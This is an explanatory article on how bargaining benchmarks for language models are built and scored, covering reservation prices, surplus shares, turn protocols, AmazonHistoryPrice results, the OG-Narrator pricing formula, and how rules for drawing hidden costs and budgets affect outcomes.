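# How buyer-seller bargaining tests for language models are built: hidden costs, turn limits and fixed action sets

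## What is a buyer-seller bargaining test for language models?

In a buyer-seller bargaining test, a language model plays the buyer or the seller and haggles over the price of an item with another model, a simple program or a person. Software carries the messages between them, records the offers, and calculates a score once they agree on a price or give up. Each negotiation is called a session, and researchers run many of them. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 sessions among five models.

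Bargaining tests are partly of practical interest, because a model that shops badly for someone loses that person's money. Bergemann and colleagues also value bargaining as a test of discipline, because the model has to stick to a number over many turns while someone argues against it. They expect a model that fails at this to fail at other jobs that require following an instruction under pressure. This is plausible, but a bargaining test alone cannot show it.

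### Limits, surplus and shares

Suppose a seller should not sell a desk for less than $60 and a buyer should not pay more than $100. These are their reservation prices, the worst price each should accept. Several tests call the seller's reservation price the cost and the buyer's the budget. Each party knows its own reservation price and has to guess the other's.

Every price from $60 to $100 leaves both parties at least as well off as no deal. This range is the bargaining zone, which many papers call the zone of possible agreement, or ZOPA. Its width, the budget minus the cost, is the surplus: $40 here. The surplus is the total gain from trading, and the price decides only how the two sides divide it. If they settle at $75, the buyer gains $25 and the seller $15, and their surplus shares are:

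- buyer: (budget − price) / (budget − cost) = 25/40 = 62.5%
- seller: (price − cost) / (budget − cost) = 15/40 = 37.5%

Without a deal, both sides gain nothing. A buyer with a reservation price of $100 who pays $99 has bargained poorly but is still a dollar better off than with no deal, while a buyer with the same reservation price who pays $105 is five dollars worse off. The second buyer has committed a limit violation, which means agreeing to a price worse than one's own reservation price. Economists call this a breach of individual rationality. The formal definition in Bergemann and colleagues' paper sets the value of such a deal at minus infinity, so no number of good bargains could make up for it.

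If we swap the numbers, the desk costs the seller $100 and the buyer has only $60. The bargaining zone is then empty, and at least one side loses at any price. At $80, for example, each side loses $20. The right outcome in such a no-zone session is no deal, but neither party can tell at the start which kind of session it is in.

The deal rate, the share of sessions that end in agreement, is hard to interpret when some sessions have no bargaining zone. Bergemann and colleagues gave each pair of models 400 items with a bargaining zone and 200 without. A pair that made no mistakes would agree on all of the 400 and none of the 200, for an overall deal rate of 67%, while a pair that agreed to every deal would reach 100%. The deal rate is informative only when researchers report it separately for the two kinds of session.

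### How a language model takes part

A language model has no real desk to sell or money to lose, so the researchers give it a stake through a prompt, a block of instructions it receives before the session. In Bergemann and colleagues' test, the prompt states the model's role, its reservation price, the formula for its gain, a description of the item and the moves available. It also gives bargaining advice, for example to open aggressively and make smaller and smaller concessions. Because the $60 limit is only text in the prompt, the model has to follow its instructions to avoid selling at $55, unless the software blocks bad deals.

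The parties then take turns. A turn is one party's move, and a round is usually one move by each. On the seller's turn, the software sends the seller model its prompt and the transcript so far. The model replies in a required format, which in Bergemann and colleagues' version has one block for private reasoning and another for up to three commands, such as making an offer, sending a message or quitting. The software keeps the reasoning hidden, carries out the commands, adds the visible results to the transcript and then prompts the buyer model.

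The format exists so that a program can recognise offers. If the buyer writes that another shop has the same desk for $70, this could be an offer, a bluff or a remark about the market. Bergemann and colleagues call the difficulty of telling these apart at scale the measurement problem. A command that enters $70 as an offer removes the doubt. The command is a binding action, which the software records and enforces, whereas the sentence about the other shop is only a message and commits nobody.

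A complete test has to specify six things. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, call four of these the protocol: who moves first, which actions are available, what each side knows, and when the session ends. The other two are the counterpart's behaviour and the payoff used to score the outcome. A gap in any of these changes what the result means. For instance, if nothing ends a session, a seller who never lowers the price risks nothing by refusing, and if the counterpart gives in to everyone, winning a large share of the surplus doesn't show skill.

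### Where the design came from

Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) is the classic treatment of how to divide a surplus. Nash asked what two bargainers should expect if both are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. He required that no other available agreement be better for both, that bargainers in symmetrical positions gain equally, and that removing options they did not choose leave their choice unchanged. Only the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains, measured from zero at no deal, meets all three conditions. For the desk, that product at price p is (100 − p)(p − 60), which peaks at $80, where each side gains $20. Whenever both parties measure their gains in money, Nash's solution gives them equal profits. His model specifies the agreement that should result but does not include offers or turns.

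*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) introduced the turns. Two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a split, and the other accepts it or rejects it and continues bargaining. Delay makes a deal worth less to each player, and this determines the result. Suppose a gain one round later is worth only a fraction of the same gain now, δ₁ for player 1 and δ₂ for player 2. Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when proposing and y the share that player 2 keeps when proposing. Player 1 has to leave player 2 exactly what waiting would be worth to player 2, so x = 1 − δ₂y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − δ₁x. Solving these gives x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). If both fractions are 0.9, the player who opens gets about 53% of the pie, and a seller who opened the bargaining over the desk would get about $81. Rubinstein also analyzed the case in which each round costs each player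 a fixed amount. If the opening player's cost is lower, that player gets the whole pie.

In both models, the parties know what there is to divide. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) hid each side's reservation price from the other. Each side submits one sealed offer, based on its own reservation price and its assessment of the other's, and the two offers determine whether a sale takes place and at what price. The usual test for language models takes its alternating turns from Rubinstein and its hidden reservation prices from Chatterjee and Samuelson.

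Bargaining in natural language came from a different field, research on dialogue systems. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) took 1,402 postings from the classifieds site Craigslist and paid online workers to bargain over the items in pairs. The resulting dataset, CraigslistBargains, contains 6,682 conversations. Both workers saw the list price, and the buyer also saw a private target set at 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 times that price. They chatted freely, but a sale required one of them to enter an offer and the other to accept it. Either could reject an offer or quit. This gave the field realistic goods to bargain over and a clear way to separate conversation from commitment.

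It did not give the parties reservation prices. In one conversation, a television is listed at $275, the buyer's target is $192, and the two settle at $225. The buyer could pay $33 more than the target because it was a goal, not a limit. The sellers had no private number. When He and colleagues trained programs on the conversations, they needed a lower limit for the seller and simply set it at 0.7 times the list price.

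In their scoring, the buyer's utility is 1 at the target price, the seller's is 1 at the list price, and both are 0 at the midpoint, which is $233.50 for the television. At $225, the buyer therefore scores about +0.2 and the seller about −0.2. The two scores always add up to zero, so a sale creates no surplus for the pair to share. Trade is worthwhile for the pair only because there is a separate penalty of −1 for failing to agree.

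Five years later, in *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023) had general-purpose language models play both buyer and seller, bargaining over a balloon. The researchers scripted the opening offers, $20 from the seller and $10 from the buyer, to keep deals within that range. After a game, another model acted as critic and gave one player three suggestions for the next game. Over 500 games, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo sold the balloon for an average of $16.26 before this advice and $17.03 after it. The average for Anthropic's Claude-v1.3 rose from $15.40 to $16.98.

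Fu and colleagues showed that models could play without any training for the task and that advice in plain words changed their prices. But their paper gives no cost for the seller and no budget for the buyer, and whether $17 is a good price for the seller depends on both. If the cost is $10 and the budget is $20, the seller gets 70% of the surplus. If the cost is $16 and the budget is $18, it gets half, and if the cost is $18, it sells at a loss. Without these figures, it is also impossible to tell whether a failed negotiation was a mistake or a sensible exit. One seller model, pressed to accept $15, answered that this would not even cover its costs, though the published rules mention none. The mistakes that stand out are inconsistencies, such as when a Cohere model refused $10 for the balloon and then offered to take $8.

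| What the test fixes | CraigslistBargains (He and colleagues) | Balloon game (Fu and colleagues) | Bilateral trade (Bergemann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | A target for the buyer | None stated | A reservation price for each side |
| First move | Unspecified; the two alternate | Seller asks $20, buyer proposes $10 | Seller posts a list price, then the buyer opens |
| Allowed moves | Free chat, plus offer, accept, reject, quit | Free text only | Messages, plus offer, accept, reject, quit, price look-up, wait |
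| End of session | Accepted offer or exit | A moderator model judges that there is a deal or none | Accepted offer, exit or 10 rounds |
| Counterpart | A person | GPT-3.5-turbo | Each of the five models in turn |
| Score | Utility around a midpoint | Final price, with deal rate in longer runs | Limit violations, surplus share and deal rate |

In *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*, Xia, He and colleagues (2024) criticised both earlier designs for not clearly defining the bargaining problem. Their own test, AmazonHistoryPrice, gives every buyer a budget and every seller a cost.

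### Why a price is easier to score than the bargaining behind it

Once both limits are set, a program can score a deal with a few lines of arithmetic, and the score doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. The program has no comparable way to check the reasoning and language that led to the deal, which is why Zhang and colleagues call negotiation "semi-verifiable."

Two buyers might both get the desk for $75. One might open at $50 and raise its offer slowly as the seller comes down. The other might announce its $100 budget in the first message and happen to face a seller who names $75 unprompted. Both would score 62.5%, so the score doesn't show that the second buyer would do badly against almost any other seller.

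Models that bargain differently can also get the same score. Zhang and colleagues multiply the deal rate in sessions with a bargaining zone by the average surplus share in the deals reached. A buyer that closes 90% of the possible deals and takes half the surplus scores 0.45, the same as one that closes half the deals and takes 90% of the surplus, but the difference would matter a lot to a company choosing between them. Among the 13 models Zhang and colleagues tested, nearly all the strongest closed almost every feasible deal. The strongest models differed in how much surplus they won and how well they read the counterpart.

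He and colleagues had already trained a program that got good prices but bargained badly. Trained to maximise its utility, it learned to name a price and refuse to change it. In conversations with paid workers, its average utility was 1.00, the same as if every deal it made had been at its ideal price, but it reached agreement only 22% of the time, compared with 84% for the version without this training. He and colleagues attribute this to the simulated partner used in training, which often gave in after a few turns of insistence, whereas people grew annoyed.

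A better price does not by itself show that a model's wording was better. In the balloon game, both GPT-4 and Claude-v1.3 wrote longer replies after repeated advice. GPT-4 used fewer words than Claude-v1.3 and got better prices and more deals, so Fu and colleagues concluded that its wording was more strategic. They may be right, but they inferred the quality of the wording from the price, and the comparison cannot show that the wording caused the better price.

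## How does one such test run, from the first offer to the score?

AmazonHistoryPrice, the test that Xia and colleagues built, is a good example to follow from start to finish because it has few rules and its score needs only arithmetic. Its models are long out of date, but researchers still use its products and most of its rules. In every session, one side was OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, which the paper calls ChatGPT. Each tested model played the buyer against ChatGPT in one set of sessions and the seller in another.

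### The products and the two hidden prices

The goods come from camelcamelcamel, a website that tracks prices on Amazon. On November 18, 2023, Xia and colleagues collected 930 products that the site listed as popular, in 18 categories. The two largest categories together hold 572 of the products, and the two smallest hold two each. Prices run up to about $4,500. For each product, they kept the description and features, along with the lowest, highest and current prices and their dates. Some price histories go back to 2009.

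The highest price on record becomes the list price, which both sides see, and the lowest becomes the seller's cost. Xia and colleagues could not find out what the products cost the seller, so they assumed that Amazon's lowest price over a long enough period is close to that cost. On average, the lowest price is 51% of the highest. The buyer's budget is 0.8 times the list price.

For example, the price of a Breville toaster oven had ranged from $279.95 to $379.95. The seller's cost is therefore $279.95, the buyer's budget is 0.8 × 379.95 = $303.96, and the surplus is $24.01.

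With these settings, 886 sessions have a bargaining zone. The other 44 are no-zone sessions, over products whose price had never dropped below 80% of its peak. Xia and colleagues also tried four other budget factors. They chose 0.8 to keep no-zone sessions to about 5%, because they expected models to behave more erratically when no sensible deal exists.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) reuses the collection, dividing its 930 products into 802 for training and 128 for testing. One version of the test in *TERMS-Bench* (2026) uses the collection's product descriptions and price ranges.

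### What a model writes on its turn

Every reply has three parts. Thought is private planning, Talk is a short message to the other side, and Action is one formal move. The software passes on Talk and Action but withholds Thought, so a buyer can reason about its budget without revealing it. There are five actions:

- **BUY:** the buyer offers a price.
- **SELL:** the seller offers a price.
- **REJECT:** either side turns down the last offer and waits for a new one.
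- **DEAL:** either side accepts the other's offer, which ends the session.
- **QUIT:** either side leaves, which ends the session without a deal.

BUY, SELL and DEAL also need a price, a quantity and the product's code name, as in "BUY $30 (1x electronics_203)."

DEAL has the strictest rule. A party may use it only after the other side has made a formal offer, and must copy that offer exactly. If the seller has entered SELL $34.50, the buyer cannot answer DEAL $33 and must instead enter BUY $33 as a new offer. This rule prevents a party from closing the session at a price the other side never agreed to, or from accepting a price that appears only in Talk.

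The models get these rules from their prompts. The buyer's prompt also says, "You can only buy things that cost less than your budget." But the published pseudocode has no step that checks a DEAL against the previous offer, or that stops a buyer from overspending or a seller from selling at a loss. The test partly measures whether the models obey these limits.

Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback*, kept the three-part reply but criticised AmazonHistoryPrice and its predecessors for offering only one simple kind of market. Their test adds monopolies, payment by instalments and sellers with a bad reputation.

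### The session, step by step

Each session covers a single product and runs like this:

1. The software gives both models the product information, the list price and the allowed actions. It gives the budget only to the buyer and the cost only to the seller.
2. The buyer replies. Its first action has to be BUY or REJECT.
3. If the buyer's action is QUIT, the session ends without a deal. If it is DEAL, the session ends at that price. Otherwise, the software passes the buyer's Talk and Action to the seller.
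4. The seller replies, and the software applies the same two checks.
5. If the session is still open, the software adds one to the count of rounds and returns to the buyer.
6. When the count reaches the maximum, the session ends without a deal.

A session is valid only if it ends properly and in the required format. Xia and colleagues left invalid sessions out of the scores.

The paper does not give the maximum number of rounds. Each model's prompt mentions a limited number of "turns," meaning rounds, but the published version has a placeholder where the number should be. Two details suggest that the limit was five. A diagram of the pricing formula described below shows offers at 50%, 60% and 70% of the budget, and the formula gives steps of that size only with a limit of five, though the diagram may be only schematic. The longest conversation in the paper also has five buyer moves. *Instructing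 LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same products and nearly the same prompts, with a stated limit of six rounds.

### A session over a memory card

In one of the published conversations, Llama-2-70b-chat, a model from Meta, tries to buy a memory card from ChatGPT. The list price is $39.99. The buyer's budget is $31.99 and the seller's cost is $14.99, so the surplus is $17.

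The buyer opens with BUY $30, which is 94% of its budget. The seller writes that it can offer the card for $35, but its action is REJECT, so the buyer has no formal offer to accept. The buyer suggests meeting in the middle and enters BUY $32, which is one cent over its budget. The seller answers with SELL $34.50. The buyer calls this "a good compromise" in its private Thought and enters DEAL $34.50.

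The buyer paid $2.51 more than its limit, even though the seller could have accepted any price down to $14.99. The buyer was doing badly from the first move, since even an immediate deal at $30 would have given it only $1.99 of the $17 surplus.

### From the price to the score

Let B be the budget, C the cost and D the deal price. The buyer's profit is B − D and the seller's is D − C. For the memory card, the buyer's profit is 31.99 − 34.50 = −$2.51, and the seller's is 34.50 − 14.99 = $19.51.

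If the test simply added up dollars, a few expensive products would outweigh hundreds of cheap ones. Xia and colleagues therefore divide each profit by the distance between budget and cost, and call the result normalised profit:

- buyer: (B − D) / |B − C| = −2.51/17.00 ≈ −0.15
- seller: (D − C) / |B − C| = 19.51/17.00 ≈ 1.15

Both are zero if there is no deal. In a session with a bargaining zone, normalised profit equals the surplus share. The seller's 1.15 means that it gained the whole $17 surplus plus another 15% of that amount, which the buyer lost.

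The vertical bars, which turn a negative difference into a positive one, matter only in no-zone sessions. If the desk that costs the seller $100 sells for $80 to a buyer with a $60 budget, each side's profit is −$20. Dividing that by 60 − 100 would give both sides a score of +0.5 despite the loss, while dividing by the absolute value, 40, gives −0.5. The two sides' normalised profits therefore add up to 1 after a deal in a session with a bargaining zone, and to −1 after a deal in a no-zone session. If the budget and the cost are equal, the researchers lower the budget very slightly to avoid dividing by zero.

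A model's total is the sum of its normalised profits over all its valid sessions. The paper calls this SNP, the sum of normalised profits, and uses it to compare models with one another. To compare a model with its counterpart, it uses a second figure called Share, which covers all the valid sessions together:

Share of the buyer = buyer's total / (buyer's total + seller's total)

The denominator is the number of deals in sessions with a bargaining zone minus the number in sessions without one. As a buyer, GPT-4 made 303 deals with a zone and 3 without, so the denominator was 300. Its total was −33.81, which gives it a Share of −11.3% and leaves ChatGPT, the seller, with 111.3%. Share is undefined if the denominator is zero or negative.

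Normalising changes the ranking. The first version of Xia and colleagues' paper, released in February 2024, also reported totals in dollars. As buyers, ChatGPT lost $933 and GPT-4 lost $1,224, but ChatGPT's normalised total was almost five times as bad as GPT-4's. Baichuan2-13B gained $1,358 but had a normalised total of −216.67.

### What the models of early 2024 did

All 14 models had negative totals as buyers. The table gives eight of them, in order of their totals in that role.

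| Model | Average first bid, as a share of budget | Total as buyer | Total as seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | −33.81 | 1,178.15 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 87% | −63.19 | 483.99 |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | −89.17 | 526.50 |
| Yi-34B | 97% | −129.76 | 579.33 |
| ChatGPT | 91% | −164.52 | 440.52 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 81% | −216.67 | −211.92 |
| Llama-2-70b | 92% | −361.26 | 415.28 |
| Qwen-7B | 100% | −753.16 | 92.86 |

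GPT-4 scored highest in both roles. As a seller, it closed 99% of the feasible deals. It also made 18 deals in the 44 no-zone sessions and profited from them overall, because the ChatGPT buyer paid more than its budget. As a buyer, GPT-4 closed only 38% of the feasible deals and on average paid slightly over its budget in them. All 14 models scored below zero as buyers, and GPT-4 ranked first because it lost the least. A buyer that entered REJECT and then QUIT in every session would have scored zero.

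The totals also depend on how many valid sessions a model completed. Mixtral-8x7B ranks above Mistral-7B as a buyer even though its average loss per valid session was slightly larger (0.125 against 0.113), because it had fewer valid sessions (505 against 786).

Some of the worst scores come mostly from models playing the wrong role, not from poor haggling. When assigned the role of buyer, Qwen-7B acted as the seller from the start in 99% of conversations, Qwen-14B in 95% and Baichuan2-13B in 69%. In one session, Baichuan2-13B was told to buy a perfume, but it welcomed ChatGPT to its store and offered the perfume for $56.

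Baichuan2-13B also produced the only positive subtotal among the buyers, +21.17 in no-zone sessions, but by accident. It told ChatGPT that an Apple Watch had a list price of $9, and ChatGPT, whose cost was $329, accepted this and sold the watch for $29. The budget and the cost were only $9.80 apart, so this one deal counted as +29.6 for the buyer, more than the whole subtotal. As a seller, Baichuan2-13B answered an $800 offer for a drone by asking for $95, then sold the drone, which had cost it $959, for $80. Xia and colleagues suspect that how the model encodes word positions makes it lose track of important information in long conversations.

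Larger models were usually better sellers. The Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters had seller totals of 50, 308 and 415. Size did not help them as buyers, where they scored −289, −306 and −361. Xia and colleagues conclude that training matters more than size for a buyer. But the models differ in many ways at once, and the paper acknowledges that it is hard to tell which aspects of training are responsible.

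They attribute the buyers' poor results mainly to high opening bids. The average first bid was between 81% and 100% of the budget, depending on the model. The budget is 80% of the list price, so a bid at 90% of the budget asks for 28% off. Because the cost is typically about half the list price, a buyer whose bid at that level is accepted at once gets only a little over a quarter of the surplus on an average product. The seller's first counteroffer usually pushes the price higher.

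A high first bid cannot fully explain a bad total, because a buyer that starts low can still go over its budget later. Llama-2-7b opened at 81% of its budget on average and GPT-4 at 90%, yet Llama-2-7b's total was more than eight times as bad.

### One human buyer

Xia and colleagues also compared the models with a person on 20 products. A co-author, a graduate student in computer science, played the buyer against ChatGPT, following the same prompt as the models. The student's first bids averaged 69% of the budget, well below the models' first bids, and the student's total score was +1.11. On the same products, ChatGPT scored +0.25, GPT-4 +0.06 and Mistral-7B −3.95.

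The paper describes the human's total as far above the models', but that total comes from only five deals. The lead over ChatGPT was 0.86, less than a buyer can gain from one very good bargain. Four of the human's 20 sessions were invalid, and the human was a student who was also an author of the test. Even so, the student obtained only 22% of the surplus in the five deals, and ChatGPT kept the rest. The small sample also makes the models look better, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 finished slightly ahead on these 20 products but well behind on the full set.

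The comparison was also meant to justify using ChatGPT as the common counterpart. Xia and colleagues argue that a human counterpart would outclass the models so heavily that the differences between them would be hard to see, and that human sessions are slow and subjective. They add that ChatGPT accepted no irrational deals in the pilot's no-zone sessions, but there were only two of these. In the full test, with ChatGPT playing both sides, 8 of 42 valid no-zone sessions ended in a deal.

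### OG-Narrator: a formula for the price and a model for the words

To find out how much of the problem lay in the buyers' choice of price, Xia and colleagues took that choice away from them. In their method, OG-Narrator, a short program called the offer generator sets the price, and the language model only writes the message that goes with it. The price in round t is:

p = (0.5 + 0.5 × t / t_max) × budget

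Here t starts at 0 and t_max is the maximum number of rounds. If the seller's latest offer is at or below p, the program enters DEAL; otherwise, it enters BUY at price p. The model then receives the action and the conversation so far, and writes a suitable line of Talk.

With a five-round limit, the offers for the memory card would be $16.00, $19.19, $22.39, $25.59 and $28.79. If the seller asked for $22 after the second offer, the program would accept, since its own next bid would have been $22.39. The formula never produces an offer or acceptance above the budget, so the buyer can't violate its limit. It doesn't take the product or the seller's arguments into account, and it uses the seller's last price only to determine whether to accept.

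Every buyer that used it improved enormously. The table shows four of the seven that Xia and colleagues tried.

| Model writing the words | Total without OG-Narrator | Total with OG-Narrator | Deal rate in no-zone sessions with OG-Narrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | −1.58 | 2,015.98 | 88% |
| Yi-34B | −129.76 | 1,650.37 | 75% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | −63.19 | 1,048.65 | 82% |
| Qwen-7B | −753.16 | 975.33 | 66% |

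The abstract of Xia and colleagues' paper reports that the method raised deal rates from 26.67% to 88.88%. The tables in the paper's first version show that both figures are for a single model, Yi-34B, and that they use different denominators. The first is 248 deals out of all 930 sessions, and the second is 799 deals out of the 899 valid ones. If we count only valid sessions in both cases, the deal rate rose from 33% to 89%.

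The models no longer made any of the decisions, so the method did not teach them to bargain. The clearest example is Phi-2, a small Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, specialised in basic Python coding and not trained for chat. It completed only 47 valid sessions on its own but 890 with the formula, which also gave it the highest total in the study.

These results also cast doubt on the ChatGPT seller, which Xia and colleagues call "vulnerable." With OG-Narrator, all seven buyers had a Share above 100%, from 141% to 285%, so ChatGPT's own total was negative against each of them. It was selling below cost, most clearly in the no-zone sessions, where the buyer's budget is below the seller's cost. The buyer never pays more than its budget, so the seller loses money on every deal there. ChatGPT still agreed to 38 of 43 such deals with Phi-2.

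ChatGPT had looked like a strong seller in the main results partly because its opponents opened so high. A buyer's score in this test depends heavily on whether it happens to exploit one particular seller's weakness, which a simple rising schedule of bids does. The results don't show how the same schedule would do against a seller that refuses to go below its cost.

Wording also seems to have mattered. The formula gives every buyer the same schedule of bids for a given product, yet the totals ranged from 975 to 2,016. The number of valid sessions varied too little to explain this, so much of the gap probably comes from how ChatGPT reacted to different messages. Oddly, the least capable writer did best, and the paper does not investigate why.

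*The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025) tested the effect of wording more directly. It had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash play both roles in 800 AmazonHistoryPrice negotiations, then used those negotiations to train a second model to rewrite the buyer's messages. The training rewarded messages that would make the seller accept or lower its price. The rewritten messages turned the buyer's losses into gains.

### Newer buyers and a stricter seller

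Liu and colleagues changed the test so that a buyer cannot profit from a seller's mistakes. Their seller is Qwen3-30B, a model from Alibaba, and the software intercepts any reply that would make it sell below its cost. If a buyer offers more than its budget, it scores −1 and the session ends. Each buyer bargained over 128 of the products, four times per product.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, set to high reasoning effort, never exceeded its budget. It made a deal in 92% of the feasible sessions and took 44% of the surplus in those deals. Its average score was +0.40 per session, whereas GPT-4's total in the original test works out to about −0.04 per valid session. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the sellers differ and Liu and colleagues also remind the buyer in their prompt to spend as little as possible, "not just reaching your budget." Still, the strongest models of 2026 had stopped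 going over budget, the basic mistake of 2024. Among weaker models, Llama-3.3-70B still did so in 16% of sessions and Qwen3-30B in 10%.

The weaker models also kept opening with high bids. With a budget of $56 for a cologne that had cost the seller $23.24, Qwen3-30B opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, the model immediately offered its full $56.

The choice of seller still had a large effect on the score. When GPT-5.4 also played the seller, the GPT-5.4 buyer closed almost exactly as many deals as before, but its share of the surplus fell from 44% to 18%.

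## How are the hidden costs and budgets chosen, and what does the choice decide?

Researchers who build a bargaining test choose the seller's cost for the item and the buyer's budget. These numbers determine whether a deal is possible, how much there is to divide, and how easily one side can work out the other's limit. Tests use quite different rules to set them, and the same model can make or lose money depending on the rule.

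### Three ways to set the limits

AmazonHistoryPrice uses a product's lowest recorded price as the cost and 0.8 times its highest as the budget, so each product has the same cost and budget in every session. Xia and colleagues did not use the current price as the list price because products tend to get cheaper the longer they have been on sale, so the current price partly reflects a product's age.

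Bergemann and colleagues, most of whom work at Yale, draw both limits at random. The catalogue for their test (the Yale test from here on) has 2,332 products: 930 with Amazon price histories and the 1,402 Craigslist postings that He and colleagues collected. If L is an item's lowest historical price and H its highest, the rule is:

- cost: any value from 0.6 × L to 0.9 × L, all equally likely
- budget: any value from 0.4 × L to H + 0.1 × (H − L), all equally likely

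A Craigslist posting has only one price, so the researchers use that price as H and assume that L, the "historical low", is half of it. They do this for 60% of the catalogue.

TERMS-Bench, a test by Zhang and colleagues, starts from the bargaining zone. Its main version draws a midpoint and a width, then sets the budget half the width above the midpoint and the cost half the width below it. For a no-zone session, it draws a gap and sets the cost half the gap above the midpoint and the budget half the gap below. With a midpoint of $80 and a width of $40, the desk costs the seller $60 and the buyer has $100. With the same midpoint and a gap of $40, the desk costs the seller $100 and the buyer has $60. The test pairs every no-zone session in this way with one that has a bargaining zone, which makes the two easy to compare.

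A second version of TERMS-Bench uses 831 of the AmazonHistoryPrice products and sets costs and budgets differently. It starts from a public reference price, such as the product's historical average. In sessions with a zone, the cost is the reference price minus a random amount, and the budget is the reference price plus another random amount. In no-zone sessions, the cost is above the reference price and the budget is the same distance below it.

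| | AmazonHistoryPrice | Yale test | TERMS-Bench, main version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lowest recorded price | Random, below the lowest recorded price | Half a width below a random midpoint |
| Budget | 0.8 × highest recorded price | Random, from far below the lowest price to just above the highest | Half a width above the midpoint |
| Prices both sides can see | Highest | Lowest and highest | The range of allowed offers |
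| No-zone sessions | 44 of 930 (5%) | 200 of 600 per pair of models (33%) | 600 of 1,800 per model (33%) |

The two rules can give very different costs and budgets for the same product. In AmazonHistoryPrice, the toaster oven has a cost of $279.95 and a budget of $303.96. Under the Yale rule, its cost could be anywhere from $168 to $252 and its budget anywhere from $112 to $390. A seller who accepted $270 would therefore lose $9.95 in AmazonHistoryPrice but make at least $18 under the Yale rule.

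### How often the Yale rule leaves no bargaining zone

Suppose an item's historical low is $100 and its high is $200. The Yale rule draws the cost from $60 to $90 and the budget from $40 to $210, a range of $170. If the cost is c, there is no bargaining zone when the budget falls between $40 and c. The probability of this is (c − 40)/170. The average cost is $75, so the overall probability is (75 − 40)/170, or about 21%.

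Bergemann and colleagues state that about 35% of the draws have no zone, but the figure for the whole catalogue is at most about 24%, so the choice of example doesn't explain the difference. Every Craigslist item has a high of exactly twice its low, which means 21% of their draws have no zone. The Amazon products are similar, with a lowest price that averages 51% of the highest. Items with steadier prices have more no-zone draws (35% for the toaster oven and 58% for an item whose price has never changed), but there are too few of them to raise the average much. The 24% limit assumes that the Amazon prices are spread around their 51% average in whatever way produces the most no-zone draws.

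The software may use a different rule from the printed one. The paper's two example sessions are over a laptop with a historical low of $800. Under the printed rule, the seller's cost should be between $480 and $720, but the costs given are $900 and $1,100. These examples could be made up. The 35% may instead describe the sessions the researchers selected, since they fixed the share of no-zone items in the tournament at a third.

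The tournament has separate deal rates for the two kinds of session, so the discrepancy does not distort them. But it leaves some doubt about how wide the bargaining zones were, and so about how hard the sessions were.

### What a party can infer from the public price

A seller who knew the AmazonHistoryPrice rule could calculate the buyer's budget to the cent from the list price, and ask for exactly $303.96 for the toaster oven. The same rule would only let a buyer estimate the seller's cost, because the ratio of cost to list price varies by product. However, the products are real and their price histories are public, so a recent model might have learned from its training data that the oven once sold for $280.

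In the Yale test, the buyer would gain more than the seller from knowing the rule that sets costs and budgets. Both sides can look up an item's historical low and high prices. For the item with a low of $100 and a high of $200, the rule would tell the buyer that no seller loses money at $90. It would tell the seller only that the buyer's budget is between $40 and $210.

In the main version of TERMS-Bench, a party's best clue to the other's limit is its own, because the two limits are always one width or one gap apart. The version with Amazon products reveals even more. The buyer's budget is at or above the public reference price whenever there is a bargaining zone and below it whenever there is none, so a buyer could tell which kind of session it was in by comparing those two numbers in its prompt. Zhang and colleagues report that models recognised no-zone sessions more cleanly in this version,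 and they credit the realistic product information. The sampling rule may be a simpler explanation, since it makes that comparison enough to identify them.

None of the three tests appears to tell the models how the researchers set the other side's limit. Neither the AmazonHistoryPrice prompts nor the published outline of the Yale prompt mentions this. In TERMS-Bench, the message a model receives each round includes its own limit, the allowed price range and the recent offers, but doesn't indicate how likely different limits are for the other side.

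The models therefore have to rely on their own assumptions, and their scores partly depend on whether these happen to match the rule. A buyer might assume that no seller will go below the lowest recorded price. This is correct in AmazonHistoryPrice, where that price is the seller's cost. In the Yale test, it is always wrong, and could cost the buyer between $10 and $40 on the item with a low of $100. Shoppers aren't told a probability distribution either, but their experience comes from the market they are buying in, while the limits in these tests come from a formula that a model has never seen.

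Public prices can also lead to deals that favor one side. When the Yale rule produces a bargaining zone for the $100–$200 item, the cost averages about $74 and the budget about $142. A price of $108 would split the surplus equally, but it is near the bottom of the historical range. A price of $130 looks moderate against that range but would give the seller about 80% of the surplus. Sellers took most of the surplus in nearly every pairing of the Yale tournament. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the seller naming the first price, but the sampling rule could also contribute.

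### What happens when only the budget changes

Xia and colleagues multiply the list price by a budget factor of 0.8 to get the buyer's budget. To test how much this choice mattered, they had the same buyer, Mistral-7B, bargain with the same ChatGPT seller using five different factors. The totals are again sums of normalised profits.

| Budget factor | Share of no-zone sessions | Total with a zone | Total without a zone | Overall total | Average per session |
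|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 71% | −257.64 | −408.29 | −665.93 | −0.86 |
| 0.6 | 31% | −491.90 | −255.95 | −747.85 | −0.95 |
| 0.8 | 5% | −60.23 | −15.75 | −75.98 | −0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 123.53 | none | 123.53 | +0.17 |
| 1.2 | 0% | 180.12 | none | 180.12 | +0.23 |

The buyer's total is −665.93 at a factor of 0.4, falls to its lowest point at 0.6, and reaches +180.12 at 1.2. At 0.4, the budget is usually below the seller's cost, so the buyer should leave in most sessions, but it often overspends instead.

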